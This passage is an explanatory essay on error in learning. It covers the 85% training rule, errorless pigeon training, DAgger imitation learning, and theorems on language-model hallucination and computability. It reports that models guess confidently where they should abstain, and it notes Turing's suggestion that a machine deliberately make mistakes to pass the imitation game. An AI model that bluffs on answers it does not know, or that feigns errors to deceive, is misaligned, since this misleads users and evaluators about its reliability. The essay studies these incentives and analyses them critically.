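A small increase in skill barely changes accuracy when the evidence is much weaker than the noise, because the learner is still guessing, or when it is much stronger, because the learner is already almost always right. As the noise shrinks, the exercises have to become harder to keep the error rate at 15.87%. Wilson and colleagues calculate that skill grows with the square root of training time if the error rate is held there, but more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of time if the difficulty is fixed.

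The rule gives the fastest learning per exercise, not the fewest mistakes. By the same equations, the number of exercises needed to move from one skill level to another is inversely proportional to x × p(x), where x = Δ/σ. The table compares the number of exercises needed at four constant error rates, scaled so that the fastest rate needs 1,000.

| Error rate during practice | Exercises needed | Mistakes made along the way |
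|---|---|---|
| 30.9% | 1,375 | 424 |
| 15.9% | 1,000 | 159 |
| 2.3% | 2,241 | 51 |
| 0.13% | about 18,200 | 25 |

Under the theory behind the 85% rule, practising at an error rate of 2.3% instead of about 15% takes just over twice as many exercises but produces only a third as many mistakes. Still easier exercises could bring the total as close to zero as desired. The equations describe average progress, and a perceptron would still need to make some mistakes, because it changes only when it gets something wrong. But even in this theory, learning more slowly would avoid most of the mistakes.

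In simulations, the rule held for a perceptron trained at 50 different error rates, with 1,000 runs at each. It also held for the small neural network, which had to decide whether handwritten digits were odd or even, or whether they were below five. The best training error rate for the network was at or near 15%, and after 5,000 exercises its accuracy on new images was around 10% higher at the best rate than at the worst.

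The 85% figure depends on the assumptions. Two other noise distributions, the Laplace and the Cauchy, give optimal error rates of 18.4% and 25%. Wilson and colleagues assume that learning changes only the amount of noise, not the shape of its distribution. They leave open what happens with more than two answers or with training in batches. The rule also doesn't apply to every learner. A Bayesian learner with a perfect memory reaches the same conclusions whatever order the examples come in, so it gains nothing from seeing them in order of difficulty.

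The rule also does not conflict with the 50% success rate in ZAYA1-8B's training. Being right half the time is no better than guessing on a task with two answers, but it shows that a model has learned a great deal when a mathematics problem has thousands of possible answers. An even mix of right and wrong answers also gives GRPO the most varied rewards.

### Pigeons that hardly ever pecked the wrong key

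Before the 1960s, psychologists generally believed that an animal had to try both the right and the wrong choice to learn the difference between them. In a typical experiment, a pigeon gets food for pecking a red key and nothing for pecking a green one. If the experimenter trains the bird on red for a long time before introducing green, the bird will peck the green key many times before it stops.

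Terrace (1963), in *Discrimination learning with and without "errors"*, showed that these errors were unnecessary. He introduced the second key early in training, at first dark and only briefly. He then gradually made it brighter and left it on for longer, until it differed from the red key only in colour. Over 28 sessions, pigeons trained in the usual way averaged more than 3,000 pecks at the wrong key, while those trained gradually averaged about 25.

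Terrace thought the two methods also had different side effects. One was behavioural contrast, in which a bird pecks the rewarded key faster once pecking the other key is no longer rewarded. He did not observe it after errorless training, but Kodera and Rilling reliably did. Its size depended on how the experimenters had introduced the second key, not on how many errors the bird had made.

Another test is to swap the colours after training. In *Reversal following Errorless Discrimination Learning*, most of the birds trained by gradual introduction adapted about as fast as those trained in the usual way, but one took much longer. Each group had only three birds, and one of those trained gradually had made errors after all. Other experimenters have found that errorless training slows relearning considerably, so it is unclear whether it makes birds less flexible.

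The pigeons avoided most mistakes because Terrace already knew which key was right and designed the training around it. They may still have learned from differences between what they expected and what happened. *Mechanisms of object recognition*, a review of research on pigeons, describes experiments in which birds first memorised the correct response to individual pictures. The experimenters then removed half the pictures, so that all the remaining pictures of one type of object required the same response. The birds already knew the response to each picture, so if learning depends on unexpected outcomes, they should learn little about what the objects in a category have in common. The review treats the results as direct evidence for error-driven learning, where "error" means a failed expectation, not a wrong peck.

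Instructions can spare people mistakes in a similar way. *Instruction consisting of a rule and set of examples and nonexamples* describes an experiment in which four people scored around chance on a pretest and then received a rule, with cases that fitted it and cases that did not. After this instruction alone, three of them missed at most one of 72 questions. All four then completed a practice session without an error and still improved, with their average response time falling from about 4.5 to 3.5 seconds.

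### What an imitator never sees

A machine can also learn from an expert's demonstrations. For example, an expert drives while a recorder stores the camera images and the expert's steering. The learner then trains on these pairs as a spam filter trains on labelled emails, and it doesn't have to drive during training.

The difficulty starts when the learner acts on its own. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed a learner that chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. Over T steps, this learner can make more than εT mistakes, because one mistake can lead to a situation the expert never got into, such as a car pointing at the edge of the road. The learner has no examples of what to do there, so it may keep making mistakes.

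In the worst case, the first mistake leads to mistakes on all the remaining steps. If ε is 0.1% and the drive has 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes is about 5 instead of 0.1. With 200 steps, it is about 19, almost four times as many. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a general limit of εT² for T steps and note that some problems do show this quadratic growth. More demonstrations of the same kind may not help, because an expert who drives well seldom gets into the situations the learner has to recover from.

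Their correction, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), lets the learner get into trouble and then asks the expert what to do.

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add these answers to the earlier examples, train a new policy on all of them, and return to step 2.

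After enough rounds, the learner has seen the situations that its own mistakes lead to. If the best available policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in those situations, the extra loss is at most about uεT, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra loss grows in proportion to εT. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the limit is no better than before.

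Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game in which the kart can fall off a track floating in space. With pure imitation, more laps from the human expert did not reduce the number of falls per lap, because the laps were all similar and showed little about how to recover from mistakes. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the kart never fell off. An earlier method from Ross and Bagnell, which gradually replaces the expert's control with the learner's, still led to about two falls per lap after 20 rounds.

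A second test used *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the imitator had no examples of what to do right in front of one, and Mario often got stuck there. With DAgger, the learner got stuck in early rounds and then learned to jump free.

The gain was smaller in a third test, reading handwritten words letter by letter, where each guess only slightly affects the next. Pure imitation identified 83.6% of the letters and DAgger 85.5%.

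DAgger needs wrong actions, and the learner has to take them because the expert can't predict which mistakes the learner will make. But falling off the track in a game harms nobody. The expert could also have demonstrated some recoveries by steering towards the edge and back, but only from errors the expert thought of.

### Other people's records and simulated crashes

Learning from logged data means training on records of past decisions and their results, such as a hospital's treatment records. The learner makes no mistakes while it trains, because it takes no actions. The people who made the original decisions may have made many mistakes, and these are often the most informative part of the record. If doctors always gave severe cases drug A, the learner cannot tell from the log whether drug B would have been better. Like a flawless demonstration, a flawless log does not show what would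 have gone wrong or how to recover.

In a simulator, the learner makes the mistakes itself, but they have no consequences outside the program. The racing and Mario experiments took place entirely inside games. Mathematics problems with an automatic checker are similarly safe, because a wrong solution uses only the computation needed to produce and check it. In these settings, a developer can allow a 50% error rate for as long as it is useful.

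The protection covers only what the simulator represents correctly. Suppose a simulated car crashes 10,000 times on roads that are always dry, until it brakes perfectly. On its first icy road, it will still brake too late. Unless someone finds out how the car behaves on ice and adds this to the simulator, the car will have to learn it in traffic.

Engineers can usually get this information without an accident, for example by measuring braking distances on an empty test track. A skid during such a test isn't a mistake, because the driver braked to find out how far the car would slide. But engineers who don't think to test on ice may first learn that it matters from a real crash.

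### Where mistakes are essential and where they are a removable cost

The argument that error is essential to learning is strongest when nobody knows the answer. The learner then has to try different options, and for some problems the limits on exploration given earlier set a minimum number of worse choices it must make. Even when an expert knows the answer, as in DAgger, the learner's mistakes show which situations it needs help with.

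The opposite view, that mistakes are a drawback that better teaching can remove, fits the pigeons and the people who received a rule. It also fits a learner that outputs "I don't know" until its evidence determines the answer, provided that the true rule is among its candidates. In each case, someone else supplied the information a mistake would have revealed, and this took effort. Terrace had to change the second key gradually over many trials, and a learner that selects easy exercises needs more of them.

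The second view is the better general account. Almost every method in this section depends on a difference, whether between a prediction and a target or between two rewards. Wrong outputs are one way to produce such a difference, but they are necessary only when the learner cannot get the same information from a teacher, a record, a measurement or a harmless rehearsal. So the fact that a superintelligence's training corrected errors is not enough to show that it must learn by failing. Anyone making that claim has to identify something the system could learn only by getting it wrong in the real world.

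## Why a trained model still gets things wrong

Once training ends, a model no longer explores or makes practice errors, but it still makes mistakes in use. Most of the mistakes described in this section come from missing information. The question may not give enough detail to determine the answer, the training data may never have contained the fact, or the model may not have had room to store it.

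### Questions that leave the answer open

Irreducible error, which remains when the inputs do not determine the answer, affects chatbots as well as spam filters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Nothing in the question shows which kind the user meant. Other questions have a definite answer that no available source contains, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. OpenAI's summary of the paper, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, concludes that accuracy will never reach 100%, no matter how large a model is or how well it searches and reasons.

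But the model can avoid a wrong answer by asking which kind of phone the user means, or by saying that it doesn't know the birthday. Neither reply is false, but both lower the model's accuracy, which is the share of questions it answers correctly.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Even when the inputs fully determine the correct answer, a learner that has seen only some of the possible inputs has to guess the answers for the rest. The no-free-lunch theorem describes how well it can guess if every possible rule linking inputs to answers is equally likely.

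Suppose three yes/no features describe an email: whether it contains a link, whether it has an attachment and whether its subject line is in capitals. That gives eight possible emails and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for labelling each one spam or good. A learner sees the correct labels of five of the emails. Eight rules agree with all five labels, one for each way of labelling the other three emails. Whatever the learner predicts for an unseen email, the prediction is correct under four of those rules and wrong under the other four.

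Every learner therefore gets half of the unseen emails wrong on average across all the rules. This is true of a neural network, a coin toss, and a program that deliberately predicts the opposite of what the evidence suggests. The same argument works for any finite number of inputs. Because the average is one half, for every learner there is also some rule that makes it wrong on at least half of the unseen inputs.

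The result depends on the assumption that all rules are equally likely. Each label is then like a separate coin toss, and five labels contain no information about the sixth. If the learner instead knows that exactly one of the three features marks spam, only three rules are possible. The learner can then work out the right rule from the labels of two emails, one with only a link and one with only an attachment, and label the other six correctly.

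Treating all rules as equally likely means assuming that there is almost certainly no pattern to find. With 20 yes/no features there are about a million possible emails, so a complete list of their labels takes about a million bits. Fewer than one in 500 of the possible rules can be described in even ten fewer bits. Real email does have patterns. The typical filter for the Spambase emails described earlier is wrong about 7% of the time, and no filter could do so well on emails it had not seen if their labels followed no pattern.

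Learning can therefore still work in a structured world. The theorem shows that no learner is best in every possible world, and that a learner succeeds when its assumptions fit the world it is in. But parts of the real world nearly meet the theorem's assumption. For example, knowing a million people's birthdays barely helps to predict the next person's, and a more intelligent learner would do no better without looking it up.

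### Missing mass

Hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce, are often about facts of this kind. How often they occur depends on how many such facts the training data lacks. The missing mass is the probability that a new example from the same source as the training data does not appear in that data.

Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but the fraction of training examples that occur exactly once is a good estimate of it. Kalai and colleagues credit this method to Alan Turing. For example, a collection of text might mention birthdays 1,000 times, with 40 celebrities mentioned 15 times each, 100 people twice each and 200 people once each. If any one mention is removed, the same person still appears among the other 999 unless that was the person's only mention, which is the case for 200 of the 1,000. The chance that the next mention will be of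 someone new is therefore about 20%.

In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala linked this quantity to hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026) describe Kalai and Vempala's model in *Innovation*. In it, a source produces true statements at different frequencies, and the training text is a random sample from that source. The trained language model then generates statements without a prompt. Any statement the source could never produce counts as a hallucination.

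Kalai and Vempala assume that the model is approximately calibrated. In this setting, that means its probabilities match the frequencies in the source. If the model gives the same probability to each of 1,000 statements, for example, their total probability has to equal their total frequency in the source. They make three further assumptions:

- True statements are rare among all plausible ones.
- Given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.
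- Given the training text, every unseen statement has the same expected frequency.

Let K be the largest possible number of true statements, U the number of statements absent from the training text, and q the probability that the guarantee fails. Then, with probability at least 1 − q,

hallucination rate ≥ missing mass − miscalibration − 2K/(qU)

With 10,000 unseen statements for each possible true one and a 5% chance of failure, the last term is 0.4%. If the missing mass is 20% and miscalibration is 1%, at least 18.6% of the model's statements are then false.

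A model that only repeated its training text would never produce a false statement, but it would assign no probability to statements that make up 20% of what the source produces. A calibrated model has to spread about that much probability over statements absent from its training text. Because it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

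### From generating answers to judging them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends this result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The central argument in both is that giving valid answers is at least as hard as recognising them.

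Consider a test in which a judge sees a question with a proposed response and decides whether the response is valid. Half of the cases are valid responses from the same source as the training data, and half are random errors. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a response if it would give that response with a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong responses to a question. The bound is

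err ≥ 2 × err_judge − V/E − δ

- err is the probability that the model gives a wrong response when it answers questions.
- err_judge is the share of cases that it misjudges in the test.
- V/E is the number of valid responses to a question divided by the number of wrong ones. If these numbers vary, V is the largest number of valid responses to any question and E the smallest number of wrong ones.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model gives responses that it rates above the threshold and how often the source gives those same responses.

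The proof treats the two ways of misjudging a response separately. If the model accepts a wrong response, it also gives that response with probability above 1/E. That response makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, because the E wrong responses share half the cases. Each such misjudgement therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_judge.

The other possible error is rejecting valid responses. The rejected valid responses make up half as much of the test as they do of the source. A calibrated model produces responses below the threshold as often as the source does. But each valid response among them has a probability of at most 1/E, so together the valid ones account for at most V/E. The rest of the probability below the threshold must go to wrong responses.

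Birthdays show how close the bound can be. Suppose that 20% of questions are about people who are absent from the training data, and that the source always gives the true date. There are 364 wrong dates for each person and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". For people it has never seen, a calibrated model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364. As a judge, it therefore rejects their true birthdays. These make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so it misjudges 10% of all cases. The miscalibration term is zero, and

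err ≥ 2 × 10% − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 19.5%

The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

A developer does not know which people future questions will be about, but can count how many appear only once in the training data. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer. If s is 20%, a calibrated model trained on 100 million examples will be wrong at least 18.0% of the time. With only a million examples, the guarantee falls to about 8%, because the third term is much larger. There is also a calibrated method whose error rate would be at most about 20.1% with 100 million examples, so s is close to the best that calibration allows. The mistakes need not be about the people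 who appear once. Their number only indicates how many others are missing.

The formula fits the fact that models rarely get national capitals wrong, since training text mentions nearly all of them many times. It does not explain why models often invent references to books and articles, even though most publications appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the model represents the facts badly, which corresponds to approximation error in the earlier breakdown of a filter's error rate.

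The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which chose each word from the previous two, illustrate this cause. Such a model has no way to choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the "she" or "he" is too far back. If the two cases are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from. In a more recent example, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", partly because it receives text in chunks such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter. A related model, R1, spelled the word out first and got the right answer.

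### What the bound does not show

A model can escape the bound by abstaining. If the birthday model answers "I don't know" about everyone it has not seen, it makes no mistakes. In the formula, err_judge is still 10%, but δ rises from zero to 20%, because the model abstains in a fifth of cases where the source would have given a date. The right-hand side falls below zero, so the bound no longer guarantees any errors.

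Calibration in this sense means matching how often the source gives each response. A model that abstains matches the source less well, but it can still report its own confidence accurately.

Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been trained to predict text but haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants. Vempala, a co-author, appears to disagree in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, where he calls hallucinations inevitable because models are calibrated to a limited dataset. Both statements can be true if Vempala's applies only to models that remain calibrated.

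Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem by itself. If the text has "I don't know" in place of a date for half of the people, a model that matches those frequencies will say "I don't know" half the time when asked about someone new, and make up a date the other half. The model has to learn to say "I don't know" when it lacks the fact, rather than at the rate found in its training text.

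### A scoring rule that makes abstaining worthwhile

Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know", but developers usually choose between versions of a model by their scores on standard tests. Of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives only partial credit. When abstaining earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right still earns 0.1 points on average. A model that can search the web must still choose between guessing and abstaining whenever the search fails.

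Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. The o4-mini model ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and score as follows: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and a loss of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that has probability p of being right can expect

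p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so answering is worthwhile only above the stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints this as 2, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds.)

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score when 80% sure | Expected score when 60% sure |
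|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | −3.0 |

Exams for people have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues' new step is to state the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. This lets one model guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it is not. When the instructions said that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right, more than o4-mini's 20.2%, but its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers was correct, so it had been right to abstain on most of those questions.

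The rule works only if the model can estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. In tests of four leading models with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, and that a single penalty doesn't reflect how much harm a particular error does.

### How often recent models are wrong

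The same experiment shows how often leading models gave wrong answers on SimpleQA in February 2026. The models first answered the questions with no mention of a penalty. The researchers then tested a check in which the model wrote two separate answers, compared them, and abstained if they disagreed. The table gives percentages of all questions. The figures for wrong answers and abstentions come from subtracting published scores, so they may be off by about a point due to rounding.

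| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct with check | Wrong with check | No answer with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the check raised every model's score. It cannot detect a mistake that a model makes the same way twice, so the models still answered 9–20% of all questions incorrectly.

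SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, such as the years when a particular Mexican politician was vice president, so these rates do not show how often the models are wrong in everyday use. The comparison between models is also rough, because the researchers used default settings and did not equalise costs.

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, showed a similar pattern on a different test. According to the website Live in the Future, it answered 57% of the questions on AA-Omniscience correctly, then the highest accuracy on that test, but had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, calculates this rate only over questions that a model does not answer correctly, so GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to a little under 40% of all the questions and abstained on only about 5%. The website calls this result structurally inevitable, but Kalai and colleagues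 attribute such behaviour to how developers test and select models, and consider it fixable.

These figures show how accuracy and abstention can diverge, but they don't measure how often the latest models are wrong, because the developers of all five models have since released newer ones.

### Models that say anything new

A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, but Das and Srivastava show that, within Kalai and Vempala's framework, it almost certainly cannot say new things without some chance of hallucinating, even if it gives up calibration. They call a model innovative if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training data. A model trained only on true statements can hallucinate only if it is innovative, because repeating those statements is always safe. Conversely, with probability at least 1 − K/U, an innovative model has some chance of hallucinating, where K/U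 is the ratio of possible true statements to unseen ones. If there are 10,000 unseen statements for each possible true one, that probability is at least 99.99%.

They also give a 99% probability, with the same numbers, that at least 99% of what the model says beyond its training data will be false. This bound does not weaken as the training text grows, unlike one of Kalai and Vempala's own bounds, which used only the first two assumptions. More data can still help by leaving the model fewer new things to say.

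The theorem covers only facts that nobody could infer from the training text, because it assumes that nothing in the text makes one unseen statement more likely than another. Much of what people want from a language model doesn't meet that assumption. For example, if a model has read that Ben was born on 3 May and that Anna was born the day after him in the same year, it can work out Anna's birthday by reasoning, even if no text states it.

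Das and Srivastava tested a case that partly violates their assumptions. They trained very simple models on 2,350 customer reviews. These models chose each word based on the previous one to six words. People and four language models then judged whether each newly generated text could be a review. The share judged not to be reviews closely followed the share of new texts. But these simple models often produce incoherent text, and Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

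### Facts that do not fit in memory

A model can abstain on facts it has not seen only if it can distinguish them from facts it has seen. Guo and Li (2026) show in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that this requires memory, and that a model with too little memory may hallucinate even if its training data contained every fact.

In their setting, a model studies a list of true claims and then gives each claim it encounters a confidence between 0 and 1. True claims are extremely rare among plausible ones and follow no pattern. Guo and Li calculate that the least memory any method needs, in bits per fact, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of confidences it gives to true claims and the distribution it gives to false ones. The same measure determined how long the gambler had to play the worse slot machine.

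A model that accepts every true claim and a share ε of the false ones needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. Suppose it has to recognise a million valid membership numbers among ten billion possible ones. If it may accept 1% of the invalid numbers, it needs about 6.6 bits for each valid one, but it would still accept about 100 million invalid numbers, or 100 for every valid one. Each further bit per valid number halves the false acceptances, and storing the list exactly would take about 14.7 bits per number.

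A model can also save memory by forgetting some facts. With about 4 bits per fact, it could recognise every valid number but accept 6% of invalid ones, or reject half of the valid numbers and accept only 0.1% of invalid ones. Raising the confidence threshold moves the model towards the second option, but cannot eliminate both kinds of error.

The better option depends on how training measures error. Under the usual logarithmic loss, Guo and Li prove that the best use of limited memory is to give high confidence to all the facts and the same confidence to some of the falsehoods. The model then cannot tell those falsehoods from facts, so it cannot rely on its confidence to decide when to abstain. Small networks trained on random strings showed this tendency, as did larger language models that the researchers trained further on made-up identifiers and real book numbers.

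Modern models have billions of parameters, but Guo and Li argue that little of this capacity may be available for any one family of random facts, because language and reasoning also need it and reduce the training loss more. This problem is different from missing data and has different remedies. A model that can consult a database doesn't have to store the facts itself. Developers can also train a model further on the facts they care about, which tends to make it devote more memory to them.

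### A hierarchy of error rates

Theorists have also studied whether there is a general limit on how low a generator's error rate can go. They use a model of text generation like the one described earlier, in which some method makes only finitely many mistakes if the possible languages can be put in a list, even an infinite one. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study collections of languages too large for even an infinite list.

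Researchers have proved that the lowest long-run share of invalid outputs an algorithm can guarantee depends on the collection of languages. For any rate above zero, such as 10%, there is a collection for which an algorithm can keep invalid outputs to that rate in the long run, but no algorithm can guarantee a lower one. There is also a collection for which no algorithm can guarantee even one valid string.

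For collections at the other end of the hierarchy, an algorithm cannot stop making mistakes but can make them ever rarer. For example, a generator that was wrong only in rounds numbered by perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) would make 1,000 mistakes in the first million rounds, a rate of 0.1%, and a million in the first trillion, a rate of 0.0001%. The rate would continue to fall toward zero.

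Panigrahi and colleagues also show that the lowest achievable error rate and the share of the language an algorithm can cover may vary separately. A collection may allow few mistakes but only narrow coverage, or broad coverage but many mistakes. They built these collections to prove that the levels of the hierarchy differ, so the results do not show where English or any other human language would fall.

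### Making errors rare enough to ignore

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, use the same distinction between endless errors and frequent errors. They were replying to theorems from computability theory that every language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. They accept them but point out that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. For example, if half of users' inputs are one character long, a quarter are two characters long and so on, inputs longer than 20 characters make up less than one in a million.

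Their main theorem applies to any fixed source of questions and any set of acceptable answers, as long as every question has at least one acceptable answer. Training on enough random questions from that source, each paired with an acceptable answer, will bring the probability of a hallucination below any chosen level. This guarantee holds with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

The proof uses a program called the Rote Memorizer, which stores every training question with its answer and returns a blank for any other question. As the number of examples grows, the program eventually stores nearly all the questions that people are likely to ask, so the missing mass shrinks towards zero. If a blank counted as an abstention, the program would never be wrong, even at the start, but Suzuki and colleagues allow for the worst case, in which a blank is an unacceptable answer.

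This can require an enormous amount of data. Suppose that users write with a 27-character alphabet and that 99.6% of their questions are at most ten characters long. To bring the hallucination probability below 1% with 99% confidence, the formula requires more than 10¹⁹ examples. In the worst case, no method needs far fewer because, as the no-free-lunch theorem shows, a learner can do little better than memorise answers that follow no pattern. No fixed amount of data is enough for every possible source of questions.

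Suzuki and colleagues don't claim that real systems need this much data. Human language is highly structured, and a learner that exploits that structure can manage with less. Suzuki and colleagues aimed to show that hallucinations that are a problem in practice come from the data or the algorithm, not from the limits proved by the computability theorems. The argument succeeds on that point, but it does not contradict Kalai and Vempala, whose result concerns how often a calibrated model hallucinates after training on a given body of text, not what would happen if the text could grow without limit.

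Whether a very low error rate is negligible depends on the use. Suzuki and colleagues compare accepting such a rate to data compression, where engineers accept a small probability of losing information, but they concede that what counts as negligible may differ between fields. At an error rate of one in a million, a system that answers a billion questions a day would give about 1,000 wrong answers, which might not matter for trivia but could for drug doses.

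The guarantee also requires the questions users ask to come from the same source as the training examples. After a model's training ends, people are born, companies change their names and courts reach new decisions, and the training text can't contain those facts. If the model has stopped learning, its missing mass therefore keeps growing. To avoid errors, it has to look such facts up or answer "I don't know."

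## What computation rules out, and where perfect play and proof exist

A model can look up a fact it lacks, but for some kinds of questions, no procedure gives the right answer in every case, even with all the relevant facts. Mathematicians proved this in the 1930s, and people have used their theorems ever since to argue that no machine can be free of error. Yet computers play some games perfectly and check mathematical proofs very reliably.

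### Turing's argument about infallible machines

The standard example is the halting problem, which is to write a checker that decides, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. An argument that goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing shows that nobody can write one. Suppose a company claims to sell such a checker. A customer can write a program called Contrary, which contains a copy of the checker and works as follows.

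1. It runs the checker on Contrary's own text.
2. If the checker answers "stops", Contrary runs forever.
3. If the checker answers "runs forever", Contrary stops.

Either answer is wrong. If the checker never answers, Contrary waits forever, and the checker has failed to report it.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to nearly every question about what a program computes, such as whether it sorts lists correctly. Suppose a program runs any program P first and starts a correct sorting routine only after P stops. The combined program sorts correctly only if P stops, so a checker for correct sorting would also solve the halting problem. Nobody can therefore write a general test that determines, for any AI system, whether it will ever make a certain kind of mistake. An engineer who has to check only one system can choose a design that makes the check possible.

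Turing (1947), in *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, considered how an opponent might use such theorems against the idea of an intelligent machine. The opponent argues that a machine built to separate provable formulas from unprovable ones must sometimes fail to answer, while a mathematician would keep looking for new methods until one worked. Turing replied that mathematicians also blunder when they try new methods, and people give them another chance. He asked for the same "fair play" for the machine, whose designers could let it give occasional wrong answers instead of none. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", but added that the theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that makes no claim to infallibility.

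A checker that predicts whether programs will stop, but has a time limit, can avoid mistakes only by sometimes declining to answer. Suppose it runs each program for a million steps and answers "stops" if the program stops in that time. Otherwise, it can answer "I don't know" and never be wrong, or answer "runs forever" and be wrong about every program that stops later. A limit of a billion steps would correct some of these mistakes, but some programs run even longer before stopping.

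Turing's conclusion therefore holds only if an infallible machine must answer every question. A program that outputs a statement only after finding a proof of it never outputs a false one, provided its axioms are true and its inference rules are sound. Such a program may still find difficult proofs.

The theorem also does not establish how often a good checker would fail. Contrary is an artificial program, written to defeat one particular checker. Hamkins and Miasnikov proved in 2006 that, for one standard type of idealised computer, a checker can be right about almost all programs. Their result holds because most randomly chosen programs on that type of computer soon run off the end of the memory tape, so it does not show that useful programs are easy to check.

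Strictly, the halting problem is unsolvable only for machines with unlimited memory. A deterministic machine with limited memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, so a checker could wait to see which happens. But the wait could be very long. Turing's example in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the Manchester computer, had about 165,000 bits of storage and therefore about 10^50,000 possible states.

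### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

Turing returned to the subject in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he completed in 1948. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent and sufficiently powerful system of logic leaves some statements undecided. Arguments that use the theorem against machine intelligence depend on the condition that a machine must not make mistakes, and Turing replied that intelligence does not require this. He gave the example of the young Gauss, who supposedly used a shortcut to add 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54 and immediately wrote down 483. A foolish teacher who had told him to add the numbers one at a time might have called this a mistake.

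Other critics complained that machines *cannot* make mistakes. In the imitation game, the test Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The critics argued that perfect arithmetic would give the machine away. Turing answered that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes deliberately. His sample conversation contains a mistake, whether or not he intended it. The player pauses for about 30 seconds, then gives the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 as 105,621, which is 100 too low.

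Turing thought the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes confused two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine depart from its design. An error of conclusion is a false statement in the machine's output, such as "0 = 1", and it can occur when every part works as intended. The abstract machines that philosophers tend to discuss have no parts that could fail, so by definition they cannot make errors of functioning. They can still make errors of conclusion, and Turing expected any machine that generalises from examples to make some.

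A language model that invents a birthday makes an error of conclusion. The processor carries out the model's calculations as designed, but the result is a false date, so more reliable hardware would not prevent the error.

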